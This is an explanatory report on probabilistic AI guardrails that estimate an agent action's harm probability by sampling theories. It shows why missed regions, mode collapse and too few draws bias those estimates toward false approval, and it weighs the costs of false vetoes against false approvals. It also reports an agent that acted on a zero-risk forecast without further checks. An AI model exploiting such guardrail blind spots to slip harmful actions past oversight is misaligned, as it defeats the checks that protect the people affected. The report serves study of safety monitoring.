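# Underestimated harm probabilities in probabilistic AI guardrails

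## How a probabilistic guardrail decides whether to allow an action

A probabilistic guardrail is a safety check on an AI agent, which is an AI system that can take actions such as running commands, sending messages, or moving money. Each time the agent proposes an action, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. This doesn't require understanding how the agent works internally, so the protection depends on the estimate. In any realistic setting, there are far too many possibilities to add up, so the guardrail bases its estimate on a sample of them. If the sample leaves out the cases in which the action causes harm, the estimate is too low and the guardrail allows a dangerous action, a mistake called a false approval.

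Suppose an agent that maintains a company's servers proposes to install a software patch. (*AI Safety* (2026) also uses a patch as its example of an action for a guardrail to check.) The guardrail simulates 1,000 futures in which the patch is installed, and the customer records survive in all of them, so it estimates the probability of harm as zero. This is below the threshold of one in a thousand, so the guardrail approves the patch. How reliable that approval is depends on how the guardrail generated the futures. Depending on the method, the chance of getting 1,000 harmless futures for the same dangerous patch can be under one percent or about three in four, as a worked example below shows.

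### The calculation

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the calculation. It starts from data *D*, a record of the past, such as which actions someone took on the servers, what state the servers were in, and what state followed. A theory τ is one complete probabilistic hypothesis about how the world works. It assigns a probability to every possible observation and a probability of harm to every action. Many theories fit the same data, and nobody knows which is right.

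Each theory starts with a prior, *P*(τ), which is its plausibility before anyone looks at the data. A common choice gives more weight to theories with shorter descriptions. The data then raise the weight of theories that gave a high probability to what happened and lower the weight of those that gave it a low one.

$$P(\tau \mid D) = \frac{P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,P(D \mid \tau')}$$

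The left-hand side is the posterior, the theory's weight after taking the data into account. The denominator only makes the weights add up to one. If two theories start with equal weights and the server logs are ninety times as probable under the first as under the second, the first ends up with ninety times the weight of the second.

Harm is represented by a yes-or-no variable *H*, which equals 1 if harm occurs. Bengio and his co-authors leave open what counts as harm. Developers don't have to write a formal rule, but they do need some process that generates information about harm, and the paper leaves building that process to future work. Different theories can include different interpretations of "harm" where its meaning is ambiguous, so the posterior also reflects that ambiguity.

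Under any single theory, the harm probability of taking action *a* in state *s* is itself a sum over the states *s′* that might follow:

$$P(H=1 \mid s,a,\tau) = \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a)\,P_{\text{harm}}(H=1 \mid s')$$

That is, take each possible next state, multiply its probability under the theory by the probability that such a state is harmful, and add up the results. The guardrail then averages across theories. Writing *x* for the situation together with the proposed action:

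$$P(H=1 \mid x, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\,P(H=1 \mid x,\tau,D)$$

The posterior predictive harm probability is the average of the harm probabilities under all theories, weighted by each theory's posterior probability. The guardrail blocks the action if this average exceeds the threshold, *C*.

Here is the patch again, with made-up weights and only three theories in play.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Harm probability under it | Contribution |
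|---|---|---|---|
| The patch changes only the logging code | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| The patch also slows the database, which now and then corrupts records | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| A forgotten backup job depends on code that the patch removes | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The contributions add up to 0.00518, about five times the threshold of 0.001, so a guardrail that computed the full sum would block the patch. About 97 percent of that total comes from a theory with one hundredth of the weight.

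Bengio and his co-authors compare the averaging to a vote in a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which one. The vote can go wrong when the correct member is in the minority, so they prefer the highest harm probability among the plausible theories to the average. A later section discusses that proposal.

The threshold applies to one action at a time. If an agent takes 25 actions in a row, each with a harm probability of 0.1, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 93 percent.

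### Why the exact sum is out of reach

When there are few enough theories, a computer can calculate the posterior predictive probability of harm using all of them. The 2024 paper includes an experiment with an "exploding bandit", a game in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten actions and collects a reward. A reward above a certain limit blows up the machine and ends the game. A hidden string of ten binary digits determines the average rewards, so there are at most 1,024 theories. With the full calculation as its guardrail, the agent caused no explosions when the threshold was low and frequent ones when it was higher. This result is relevant to where to set the threshold, but not to what happens when a guardrail has to sample theories, because this guardrail used all of them.

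If the string were a hundred digits long, there would be about 10³⁰ theories. A theory of a company's servers, staff and customers has no fixed length. Comparing two given theories is still fairly easy in principle, since it only requires multiplying prior by likelihood for each and taking the ratio. Calculating the posterior is infeasible because its denominator is a sum over every theory, including those nobody has thought of. The sum over next states also becomes infeasible once "next state" means weeks of branching consequences.

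One substitute is Monte Carlo sampling. The guardrail draws *N* theories at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior weight, and takes the plain average of their harm probabilities:

$$\hat{P}(H=1 \mid x, D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(H=1 \mid x,\tau_i,D)$$

With enough draws from the true posterior, this average converges to the exact value. Drawing from the true posterior is also hard, so in practice the draws come from an approximation. This report uses "sampler" for whatever procedure or neural network supplies them. Bengio and colleagues mention the crudest approximation, which puts all the weight on the single most probable theory. For the patch, that would be the logging theory, so the estimate would be 0.0001 and the guardrail would allow the patch.

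The other substitute is amortized inference. Developers train a neural network in advance to approximate the result of the calculation. Most of the computing happens once, during training, so each later query takes little compute. The network can be the sampler that proposes theories, or it can return the harm probability directly.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that can answer a query directly or by sampling. For a direct answer, the central network, called the Predictor, responds in one step. For a sampled answer, a second component, called the Explainer, proposes a small set of relevant statements whose truth is unknown, such as "a backup job still depends on the removed code" in the case of the patch. The Predictor supplies probabilities for these statements, and the system averages over several such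 sets. Bengio and colleagues compare the direct answer to fast, intuitive thinking and concede that it may be incoherent and brittle in unfamiliar situations.

The direct answer also fails in a way that is harder to notice. With Monte Carlo sampling, an engineer can count the samples and draw more. A network that maps each query to one number has no sample count to check, and repeating the query returns the same number. If its training didn't cover forgotten backup jobs, its estimate for this patch will be low every time. The Explainer may help, but only if it proposes the statement about the backup job, because otherwise the average omits the statement that matters.

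### Sampling over theories and sampling over outcomes

The calculation sums over theories and over the outcomes within each theory. A sampler draws from both, so it can miss a theory or miss an outcome within a theory it has drawn. The phrase "a thousand simulated futures" doesn't specify how many theories the sampler drew or how many outcomes it drew from each.

If the guardrail draws a new theory for every future and the numbers in the table are right, it should see about five harmful futures in 1,000, with a roughly 0.6 percent chance of seeing none. Seeing none would therefore be decent evidence that the patch is safer than those numbers indicate.

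Setting up a theory may take a lot of computation, so suppose the guardrail draws only ten theories and runs 100 futures under each. The backup theory has a weight of 0.01, so ten draws miss it about 90 percent of the time, and the remaining theories predict little harm. The chance that all 1,000 futures are free of harm rises to about 76 percent, even though the patch and the number of futures are the same. Running a million more futures under the logging theory would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of that theory's probability of harm, which is 0.0001.

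The sampler can also draw the backup theory and still miss the harm. If the job runs only on the last day of the month and each simulation stops after a day, the sample includes the right theory but not the harmful outcome. Both failures involve a missed region, a part of the posterior or of the outcomes that the sampler never or almost never reaches. The fix for a missing theory is to sample more varied theories, while the fix for a missing outcome is to run longer or better-aimed simulations.

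### Where the proposal comes from, and the 2026 rule

The general scheme comes from a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues for "guaranteed safe AI". Bengio and colleagues summarise such a system as having a world model, a safety specification that defines which states of the world are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an action or policy violates the specification. In the Bayesian guardrail, the posterior over theories is the world model, the variable *H* is the specification, and the comparison with the threshold is the verifier. In 2024, Bengio's group added upper bounds on the true harm probability for the verifier to use.

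In 2025, Bengio and a larger group proposed "Scientist AI", a system trained to predict the world without having goals in it. One of its proposed uses is guarding other AI systems. In June of that year, Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build it. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine piece from November 2026.

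LawZero's design paper of July 2026 changes the decision rule. The 2024 guardrail compares a probability of harm with a fixed limit. The 2026 guardrail compares the harm expected after releasing an answer with the harm expected after withholding it, and it measures the difference in log-odds, where logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

$$\Delta = \max\bigl\{0,\ \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{withhold})\bigr\}$$

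Here *Q* is the Predictor's estimate and *c* is the context. The system withholds the answer whenever Δ reaches a limit α. Releasing and withholding the answer both count as interventions, so the Predictor has to estimate the effects of each.

The new test can be stricter or looser than the old one. Suppose releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The log-odds rise by about 4.6, so with α = 1 the system withholds the answer, while a fixed limit of one percent would have allowed it. If release instead raises the probability from 10 to 20 percent, the log-odds rise by only 0.8, so the new test allows an answer that the fixed limit would block. The rationale is that the system should be judged only on the harm it adds. That seems sensible where the background risk is high for unrelated reasons, though an increase from 10 to 20 percent is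 not small.

The rule also assumes that withholding an action is safer than taking it. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may do more damage than one that finishes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say that a guardrail on actions needs a conservative default.

The comparison doesn't remove the sampling problem either, because both terms are estimates. To keep the log-odds finite, the paper replaces any probability below a small floor with the floor itself. If a sampler finds no harm with the answer released and none with it withheld, both probabilities are set to the floor, Δ is exactly zero, and the guardrail releases the answer. To compensate, the paper chooses α conservatively, with an allowance for estimation error, but leaves measuring that error to future work.

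### What exists and what is still on paper

The 2024 bandit game is a working toy example of the Bayesian guardrail itself. The 2026 paper is a theoretical design. It states requirements for the step that turns raw text into training data but gives no finished algorithm, and its accuracy results hold in the limit of enough data and computing power. Its main theorem, discussed in a later section, covers predictors that go wrong in a coordinated way. It excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and a missed region is normally a mistake of this kind.

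*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's statement accompanying the paper, describes the paper as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, with proposed experiments to test them. On its *Research* page, LawZero says it expects the Scientist AI to provide guardrails. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and to use the system first as a guardrail.

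Existing systems such as SafePred, SafeMCP, JANUS and SeerGuard are looser versions of this kind of guardrail. They use a language model as the world model to forecast what a proposed action would lead to, and they revise or block the action if the forecast breaks a safety rule. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this general design. The forecasters in the study return a label, risky or not, with the rules at stake and a reason. They don't derive the label from a posterior over theories, so the results are more relevant to forecasting than to averaging over theories.

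Results for forecast-based gates are mixed. In office-style computer tasks, four agents followed the safety rules more closely with a gate but used about six times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). In simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose for one agent and fell for the other three. When Zhao and colleagues tested seven forecasting models on recorded runs, several caught a much smaller share of the risky steps when they had to forecast beyond the immediate action. Their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable because harmless steps can dominate such records, and a model scores well by labelling those steps harmless.

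The researchers also reviewed how the agents used the forecasts. In one computer task, the agent was free to consult or ignore the forecaster. It received a forecast of zero risk and then, without further checks, carried out the action it had already prepared.

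## Why sampling errors tend toward false safety

A guardrail can estimate zero risk for a dangerous action because it took too few samples, or because its sampler never reaches the region where the harm occurs. Either problem usually makes the estimate too low. Taking more samples fixes the first problem, but with the second it only makes the wrong estimate look more precise.

### Too few draws

Suppose an action has a harm probability of one in 10,000, and a guardrail estimates it from 1,000 draws using a fair sampler, which draws theories and outcomes in proportion to their posterior weights. The chance that no draw contains harm is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent, in which case the guardrail reports a probability of zero. In the other 10 percent of runs, it reports at least one in 1,000, which is ten times the true probability. No run can give the correct probability, because an estimate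 from 1,000 draws is always a multiple of 0.001.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs equals the true probability, but the guardrail decides on each action after a single run. If the threshold is one in 20,000, the guardrail should block this action, but it approves it about nine times in ten. The large overestimate in the tenth run balances the average but blocks the action only that one time.

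How strongly the estimate tends to be too low depends on the expected number of harmful draws, which is the number of draws times the harm probability.

| Expected harmful draws | Chance that the estimate is zero | Chance that the estimate is below the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 61% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 3 | 5% | 42% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 46% |
| 100 | effectively 0% | 49% |

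The estimate is about as likely to be too high as too low when the expected number of harmful draws is ten or more. It tends strongly toward zero when the expected number is less than one, which is usual for rare and serious harms unless the guardrail takes an enormous number of draws.

Surgeons have the same problem with complications that they haven't seen yet. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind them of a simple formula. After *n* operations without the complication, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. The formula is known as the rule of three, and it takes one line to derive. If the harm probability is *p*, the chance of *n* clean draws is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the largest *p* that a clean run doesn't rule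 out:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n}$$

For the software patch, 1,000 clean futures give a 95 percent upper bound of 0.003. That is three times the threshold of 0.001, so even a fair sampler would need about 3,000 clean futures to support an approval. Showing that a harm probability is at most one in a million takes about three million clean draws at 95 percent confidence, or 4.6 million at 99 percent, and each new action requires a new set. If one draw contains harm, the 95 percent bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

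The 95 percent describes the method's reliability. If the harm probability were above 3/*n*, fewer than one run in twenty would come out clean. This is different from a 95 percent probability that this particular action is safe, which can't be calculated without a prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the choice of prior matters. In one example, a new contrast agent for medical imaging has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, the 95 percent limit falls to 0.11 percent. Even the usual priors meant to be neutral give limits ranging from almost zero to 13 percent after 20 clean cases. A guardrail developer could therefore justify a very low estimate after a handful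 of clean draws, even though the estimate came almost entirely from the prior.

Always using the upper bound for caution can also understate a risk. The daughter of one of the three authors was the first newborn to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound of 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8 percent probability that she had the disorder, while the authors' best estimate of that rate gave 5.3 percent. LawZero's 2026 rule is open to the same mistake, because a high bound on the harm expected from withholding an answer shrinks the difference that the rule measures, which favours releasing the answer.

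### How far testing can go

The arithmetic behind three million draws per action can make testing infeasible when the required failure rate is very low. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies it to systems such as flight controls, with a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so waiting for a single failure takes 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. An estimate based on a single failure would still have a large statistical error.

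As a shortcut, engineers can record how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs, then extrapolate the trend. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

A guardrail can be tested faster than flight controls in a laboratory because its tests are simulations, which can run much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same requirement if each test took a tenth of a second. They set this case aside because flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, but an agent that proposes a few consequential actions a day is closer to the slow system. At a tenth of a second per simulated future,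 three million draws take three and a half days on one processor, or five minutes on a thousand. Simulating weeks of events in a company would probably take much longer than a tenth of a second, and the guardrail also has to judge whether each future is harmful.

Sampling can sometimes support a low estimate, assuming the sampler is fair. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels people can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. For a guardrail with a moderate threshold and a simulator that needs little computing power per run, adding more computing power can solve the shortage of draws.

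### A region the sampler never reaches

Suppose instead that the sampler can't reach part of the posterior. Call the weight of this missed region *m*, so the part that the sampler does reach has weight 1 − *m*. Let *h*ₛₑₑₙ be the average harm probability in the part it reaches and *h*ₘᵢₛₛₑ𝒹 the average in the missed region. The true harm probability is the weighted average of the two. If the sampler keeps the right proportions within the part it reaches, then more draws bring the estimate closer to *h*ₛₑₑₙ, and the remaining error is

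$$\text{estimate} - \text{truth} = h_{\text{seen}} - \bigl[(1-m)\,h_{\text{seen}} + m\,h_{\text{missed}}\bigr] = m\,(h_{\text{seen}} - h_{\text{missed}})$$

The error in this formula depends on how much the sampler misses and how harmful the missed part is compared with the rest, not on the number of draws.

A guardrail might estimate a harm probability of 0.001 but miss a region with one percent of the weight. The estimate is too high by 0.00001 if the action is harmless throughout that region, and too low by 0.00999 if the action is certain to cause harm there. The second error is 999 times as large as the first, and it makes the true harm probability about eleven times the estimate.

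Sampling errors tend toward false safety because the estimated harm probability is close to zero, so the true probability can be much higher than the estimate but only slightly lower. This doesn't assume that samplers tend to miss dangerous theories. If the missed theories are exactly as harmful on average as the sampled ones, the error is zero.

In the patch example, a sampler that can't produce the theory about the forgotten backup job will settle at 0.00018, the average harm probability under the other two theories. The guardrail will then approve the patch, although the full sum was 0.00518, about five times the threshold.

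The rule of three fails in the same way. Three million clean draws show, at 95 percent confidence, that the sampler generates harm less than about once in a million draws, but the posterior predictive harm probability could still be anywhere up to roughly *m*, the share of the posterior that the sampler misses. To rule out a false approval without knowing anything about the missed region, the developers would have to show that *m* is smaller than the threshold. For a threshold of one in a million, the sampler would have to cover more than 99.9999 percent of the posterior.

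The bias reverses when the theories the sampler misses predict less harm than the ones it draws. Suppose a sampler has learned mainly from incident reports, and the theories it proposes give an action a 30 percent chance of harm. If it misses a fifth of the posterior, in which the action is harmless, the true probability is 24 percent and the estimate is too high. Steering a sampler toward failures also raises the estimate too far unless the guardrail corrects for the steering. Overestimates can cause false vetoes, which have their own drawbacks. But a guardrail only approves actions whose estimates are below the threshold. If *m* is the missed share of the posterior, those estimates can be too high by at most *m* times the threshold, so any large error among approved actions is an underestimate.

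### Why training leaves regions out

Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2024 that amortized inference would make the posterior tractable, and listed the effect of the network's errors among their open problems. Some of those errors arise because developers can score any given theory but have no supply of theories drawn from the posterior to train on, which limits their choice of training objective.

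A common objective is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions *P* and *Q* it is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

and its unit is the nat. The order matters. If *P* is the target and *Q* is the model, *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) is the forward KL, which averages over the target. Swapping them gives the reverse KL, which averages over whatever the model produces. Developers can compute the reverse KL from the model's own draws, while the forward KL calls for samples from the target, as *Mitigating mode collapse in normalizing flows by annealing with an adaptive schedule* (2025) explains. That paper also found that training on the reverse KL is prone to mode collapse, in which the model concentrates on some peaks (modes) of the target and drops others.

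A single harm probability is enough to show the difference. Suppose the true value is 0.001 and a network reports 0.000001.

$$\text{Forward: } 0.001 \ln\frac{0.001}{0.000001} + 0.999 \ln\frac{0.999}{0.999999} \approx 0.0059$$

$$\text{Reverse: } 0.000001 \ln\frac{0.000001}{0.001} + 0.999999 \ln\frac{0.999999}{0.999} \approx 0.0010$$

The reverse KL penalizes this thousandfold underestimate about one sixth as much as the forward KL does. If the network reports exactly zero, the forward KL becomes infinite, while the reverse KL stays at about 0.0010. If the network instead reports 0.01, ten times the true probability, the reverse KL is about 0.014, fourteen times as large as for the thousandfold underestimate.

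The same thing happens with whole theories. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, shows that when a target is made of separate components, a model that perfectly reproduces a component of weight π and ignores everything else has a reverse KL of exactly −ln π. A sampler that drops the backup theory and perfectly reproduces the other 99 percent of the posterior would therefore have a loss of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. The loss depends only on the missing theory's weight, so it would be the same whether that theory predicted a harmless delay or the deletion of every customer record.

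A larger network may not solve this. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) studied a linear model trained on the reverse KL and found that collapse was an attractor, a state toward which training tends to move. The paper attributes the collapse to a bias in the training process and rules out a lack of expressive power as the cause. Different random starting weights led the model to learn different numbers of modes.

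Forward KL doesn't help if the training data have the same gap. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows, for a mixture model, that if the data come from only some of the modes, the best solution under forward KL puts no weight on the rest. The Scientist AI proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) could have this problem because it uses one network to generate theories and another to answer questions, and the second learns partly from synthetic data that the first produces. If the theory generator never proposes a forgotten backup job, the synthetic data will contain no cases of records being deleted because of one, and the second network will learn a harm probability that is too low even if it is trained accurately. The proposal allows developers to mix in real data, which would help if similar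 accidents had already happened and been recorded.

Bengio and his co-authors suggest generating theories with objectives from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its score. For theories, the score would be the prior times the likelihood, so a perfectly trained GFlowNet would be a fair sampler. Bengio and his co-authors expect this kind of objective to push the network to cover all the plausible hypotheses, though they say it has so far been tried only on short theories in narrow domains. The older alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves from one theory to another in small steps, and they note that it can be very slow and inaccurate because it has trouble moving between separate modes.

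The guarantee for GFlowNets requires a balance condition to hold on every path by which the network could build an object. Training enforces it only on the paths that the network actually tries. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Boosted GFlowNets*, show how this creates missed regions. Let *A* be the paths to easily reached objects, *B* the paths to the others, and *Q* the probability that training visits each group. The average loss *L* splits into two parts:

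$$\mathbb{E}[L] = Q(A)\,\mathbb{E}[L \mid A] + Q(B)\,\mathbb{E}[L \mid B]$$

The network soon fits the easy paths, so the first term goes to zero. The second term is small whenever *Q*(*B*) is small, however badly the network fits the paths in *B*. If training visits *B* once in a million tries, an average loss of 100 there adds only 0.0001 to the total. The network keeps returning to the easy region and becomes even more likely to visit it.

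Suppose the GFlowNet builds the backup theory by adding four facts about the servers, and has a one percent chance of adding the right fact at each step. It will then complete the theory about once in 100 million attempts. Theories in which harm comes from an unusual combination of circumstances may often need many such steps, but harmless theories can be just as complicated.

*Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) connects this problem to the reverse KL. When a network trains on its own draws with trajectory balance, a standard GFlowNet objective, the expected gradient equals that of the reverse KL up to a constant factor. In the paper's experiments, every method that trained this way without gradient information suffered severe mode collapse. Training on samples from a separate search procedure improved coverage.

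### How much trained samplers miss

The available measurements come from grids, peptides, plant genomes and mathematical test functions, where researchers can count the modes or calculate the right answer. The percentages won't apply to theories about a company's servers, but they show that trained samplers easily miss parts of the distribution even on much simpler problems.

Dall'Antonia and colleagues trained GFlowNets on a 31-by-31 grid with several separate areas of high reward. On a ring-shaped target, a single network stopped improving at an error of 0.0017. When they trained a second network on what the first had left uncovered, the error fell to 0.00026 with the same total number of training rounds. On a target with eight peaks, adding a second network reduced the error only from 0.0018 to 0.0016.

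In the peptide experiment, the number of distinct high-scoring peptides found depended heavily on luck. A single network found an average of 33. With some noise in training, the average rose to about 70,000, but the standard deviation across five runs was about 105,000, so some runs must have found far fewer than others under the same settings.

Younis, Viviano and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, tested whether more computing power solves the problem in *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026). Each method had a total of 262 million attempts to find 1,024 optimal genotypes in a plant-breeding task. Sixty-four networks that averaged their updates, the standard way to spread training over many machines, found 20 percent of the optima. Sixty-four independent networks found 31 percent. The researchers' own method, in which a classifier assigns each network its own region to search and passes useful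 attempts between networks, found 39 percent.

That task has only about a million possible genotypes, so the budget allowed roughly 250 attempts for each one. The best method still missed 61 percent of the optima. With 64 networks sharing the budget, each trained for less time, so a different split might do better. In a separate test on a grid with 1,024 peaks, four cooperating networks together covered all the peaks almost evenly. Good coverage is therefore possible, but the training loss isn't enough to tell whether a sampler has achieved it. Younis and colleagues point out that the loss can look converged while the network badly violates the balance condition on modes it hasn't discovered.

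Training several samplers separately does not ensure that each covers what the others miss. In the grid experiments, independent networks kept rediscovering the same modes. Butler and Finelli raised a similar objection to running three separately written programs and letting them vote. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, but a shared weakness makes the programs fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed that the failures were independent would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would have if the failures were independent.

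Standard checks can fail to detect that a sampler is missing much of its target. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, examined the effective sample size, a score based on how well a sampler's own draws match the target, with 1 as the best value. A constructed sampler scored 0.99 while missing 87 percent of the target's probability. Networks trained on the reverse KL scored between 0.91 and 0.97 while missing 78 to 87 percent. They scored well because they fitted the parts they covered, and the score is computed only from those parts. *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) also reports a model that covered about half of a test landscape but had an effective sample size above 0.97.

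A sampler can also reach every region but visit them in the wrong proportions. Xu trained the same type of sampler twice on a target with 32 regions, changing only one training setting. One version reached a single region and missed 57 percent of the probability. The other reached all 32 but visited some too rarely, and those shortfalls added up to 56 percent of the probability. Visiting a region too rarely can be as dangerous for a guardrail as missing it. If the backup theory turns up once in 10,000 draws when its weight is one in 100, the estimate for the patch settles at about 0.00023, still well below the threshold, although an engineer who inspected the draws would find the backup theory among them.

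Xu also built a way to look for missing regions that takes less computation. It searches for peaks from many random starting points, estimates the weight of each peak, and compares that weight with how often the sampler visits the peak. On the two harder test targets, it estimated the missing share to within about 0.001, using less than three percent of the computation needed to train the sampler. That is accurate enough to expose a sampler that misses most of its target, but not accurate enough for a guardrail with a threshold of 0.001, because an undetected region of that size could hold enough harm to cause a false approval. On one target where nothing was missing, the check gave a missing share of 0.6 percent.

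A larger search would reduce this error, but Xu proves that no such search can guarantee that nothing is missing. For any set of points an algorithm checks, there is another target that matches at those points, to within the algorithm's precision, but has almost all of its probability elsewhere. The proof applies when the algorithm has only the values at the points it has checked, and it doesn't cover cases like the exploding-bandit game, where a computer can check every theory.

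## Why a false approval costs more than a false veto

So far, the threshold of one in a thousand for the patch has been an assumption. Developers can derive a threshold by comparing the loss from the harm with the loss from blocking an action that would have been harmless. If the loss from the harm is much larger, the threshold is low, and a false approval can do far more damage than a false veto.

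### The threshold that follows from the costs

Let *p* be the true harm probability of an action. Approving the action costs *c*ₕₐᵣₘ with probability *p*. Blocking it costs *c*ᵥₑₜₒ with probability 1 − *p*, because blocking a harmful action wastes nothing. Approval has the lower expected cost when

$$p\,c_{\text{harm}} < (1-p)\,c_{\text{veto}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{c_{\text{veto}}}{c_{\text{veto}} + c_{\text{harm}}}$$

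*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for any yes-or-no classifier whose two kinds of mistake are not equally bad. Under this rule, a threshold of 0.001 for the patch implies that losing the customer records is 999 times as bad as needlessly going without the patch.

Elkan warns that people often measure outcomes from different starting points, and recommends comparing every outcome with the situation before the decision. A harmful action may still do some good, which should be subtracted from the harm. Suppose an action brings a benefit of 2 whether or not it also does damage of 5. If the damage occurs, the company is 3 worse off than after a veto, so the veto threshold is 2/(2 + 3), or 40 percent. Using the full 5 would lower the threshold to 29 percent and block some actions worth taking. The correction is negligible when the harm is a million times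 the benefit.

The right threshold also depends on the action. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2 percent of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15 percent, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2 percent. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that a separate threshold for each case can handle such varying costs. An agent that both renames files and transfers money would also need thresholds that vary with the action.

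### What each mistake costs

Suppose harm costs 1,000,000 and a needless veto costs 1. The threshold is then 1/1,000,001, or about one in a million.

| True harm probability | Expected loss if approved | Expected loss if vetoed | Cost of choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 (false veto) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 | 9 (false approval) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 999 (false approval) |
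| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 0.9 | about 100,000 (false approval) |

The cost of choosing wrongly is the distance between the true probability and the threshold, multiplied by the sum of the two costs. A given distance therefore costs the same in either direction. A false approval can cost more because the true probability can be much further above the threshold than below it. A false veto costs at most 1, even if the action is perfectly safe, while a false approval can cost up to 1,000,000.

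This comparison is between single mistakes. Blocking 1,110 actions that each carry a one in ten million risk causes as much loss as approving one action with a one in a thousand risk. A busy agent could propose that many harmless actions in a short time, so a guardrail that vetoes nearly everything can cause more loss than it prevents.

False vetoes can also lead to false approvals. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) argues that guards that can only label actions safe or unsafe send every uncertain case to the user, who learns to approve the alerts without scrutiny. The paper describes a guard that can execute an action, refuse it, or ask the user.

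The threshold for asking a person is slightly different. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) assumes that asking costs the same whether or not the agent was right, so the agent should ask whenever its probability of error is above the cost of asking divided by the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, this threshold is 25 percent. With the same cost ratio, the veto threshold is 20 percent, because a veto costs nothing when the action was harmful.

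### The objection that extra caution counts the harm twice

If the threshold is already this low, it isn't obvious why a guardrail should also raise its estimates or give more weight to pessimistic theories. The case against doing so goes like this:

1. A guardrail should choose the option with the lower expected cost.
2. The expected costs depend only on the harm probability and the costs of the two mistakes.
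3. The threshold already reflects those costs. It is one in a million because the harm is a million times as bad as a needless veto.
4. The posterior predictive harm probability already reflects uncertainty about which theory is right, because it averages over all of them.
5. Raising the probability further therefore counts the same harm twice and blocks actions worth taking.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove a version of this for decisions about when to ask. They assume the estimates are calibrated, so that, for example, 90 percent of the predictions given a 90 percent chance of being right are right. Under that assumption, the cost-based threshold is the only one that minimizes expected cost. They also prove that a constant bias in the estimates, in either direction, raises the expected cost.

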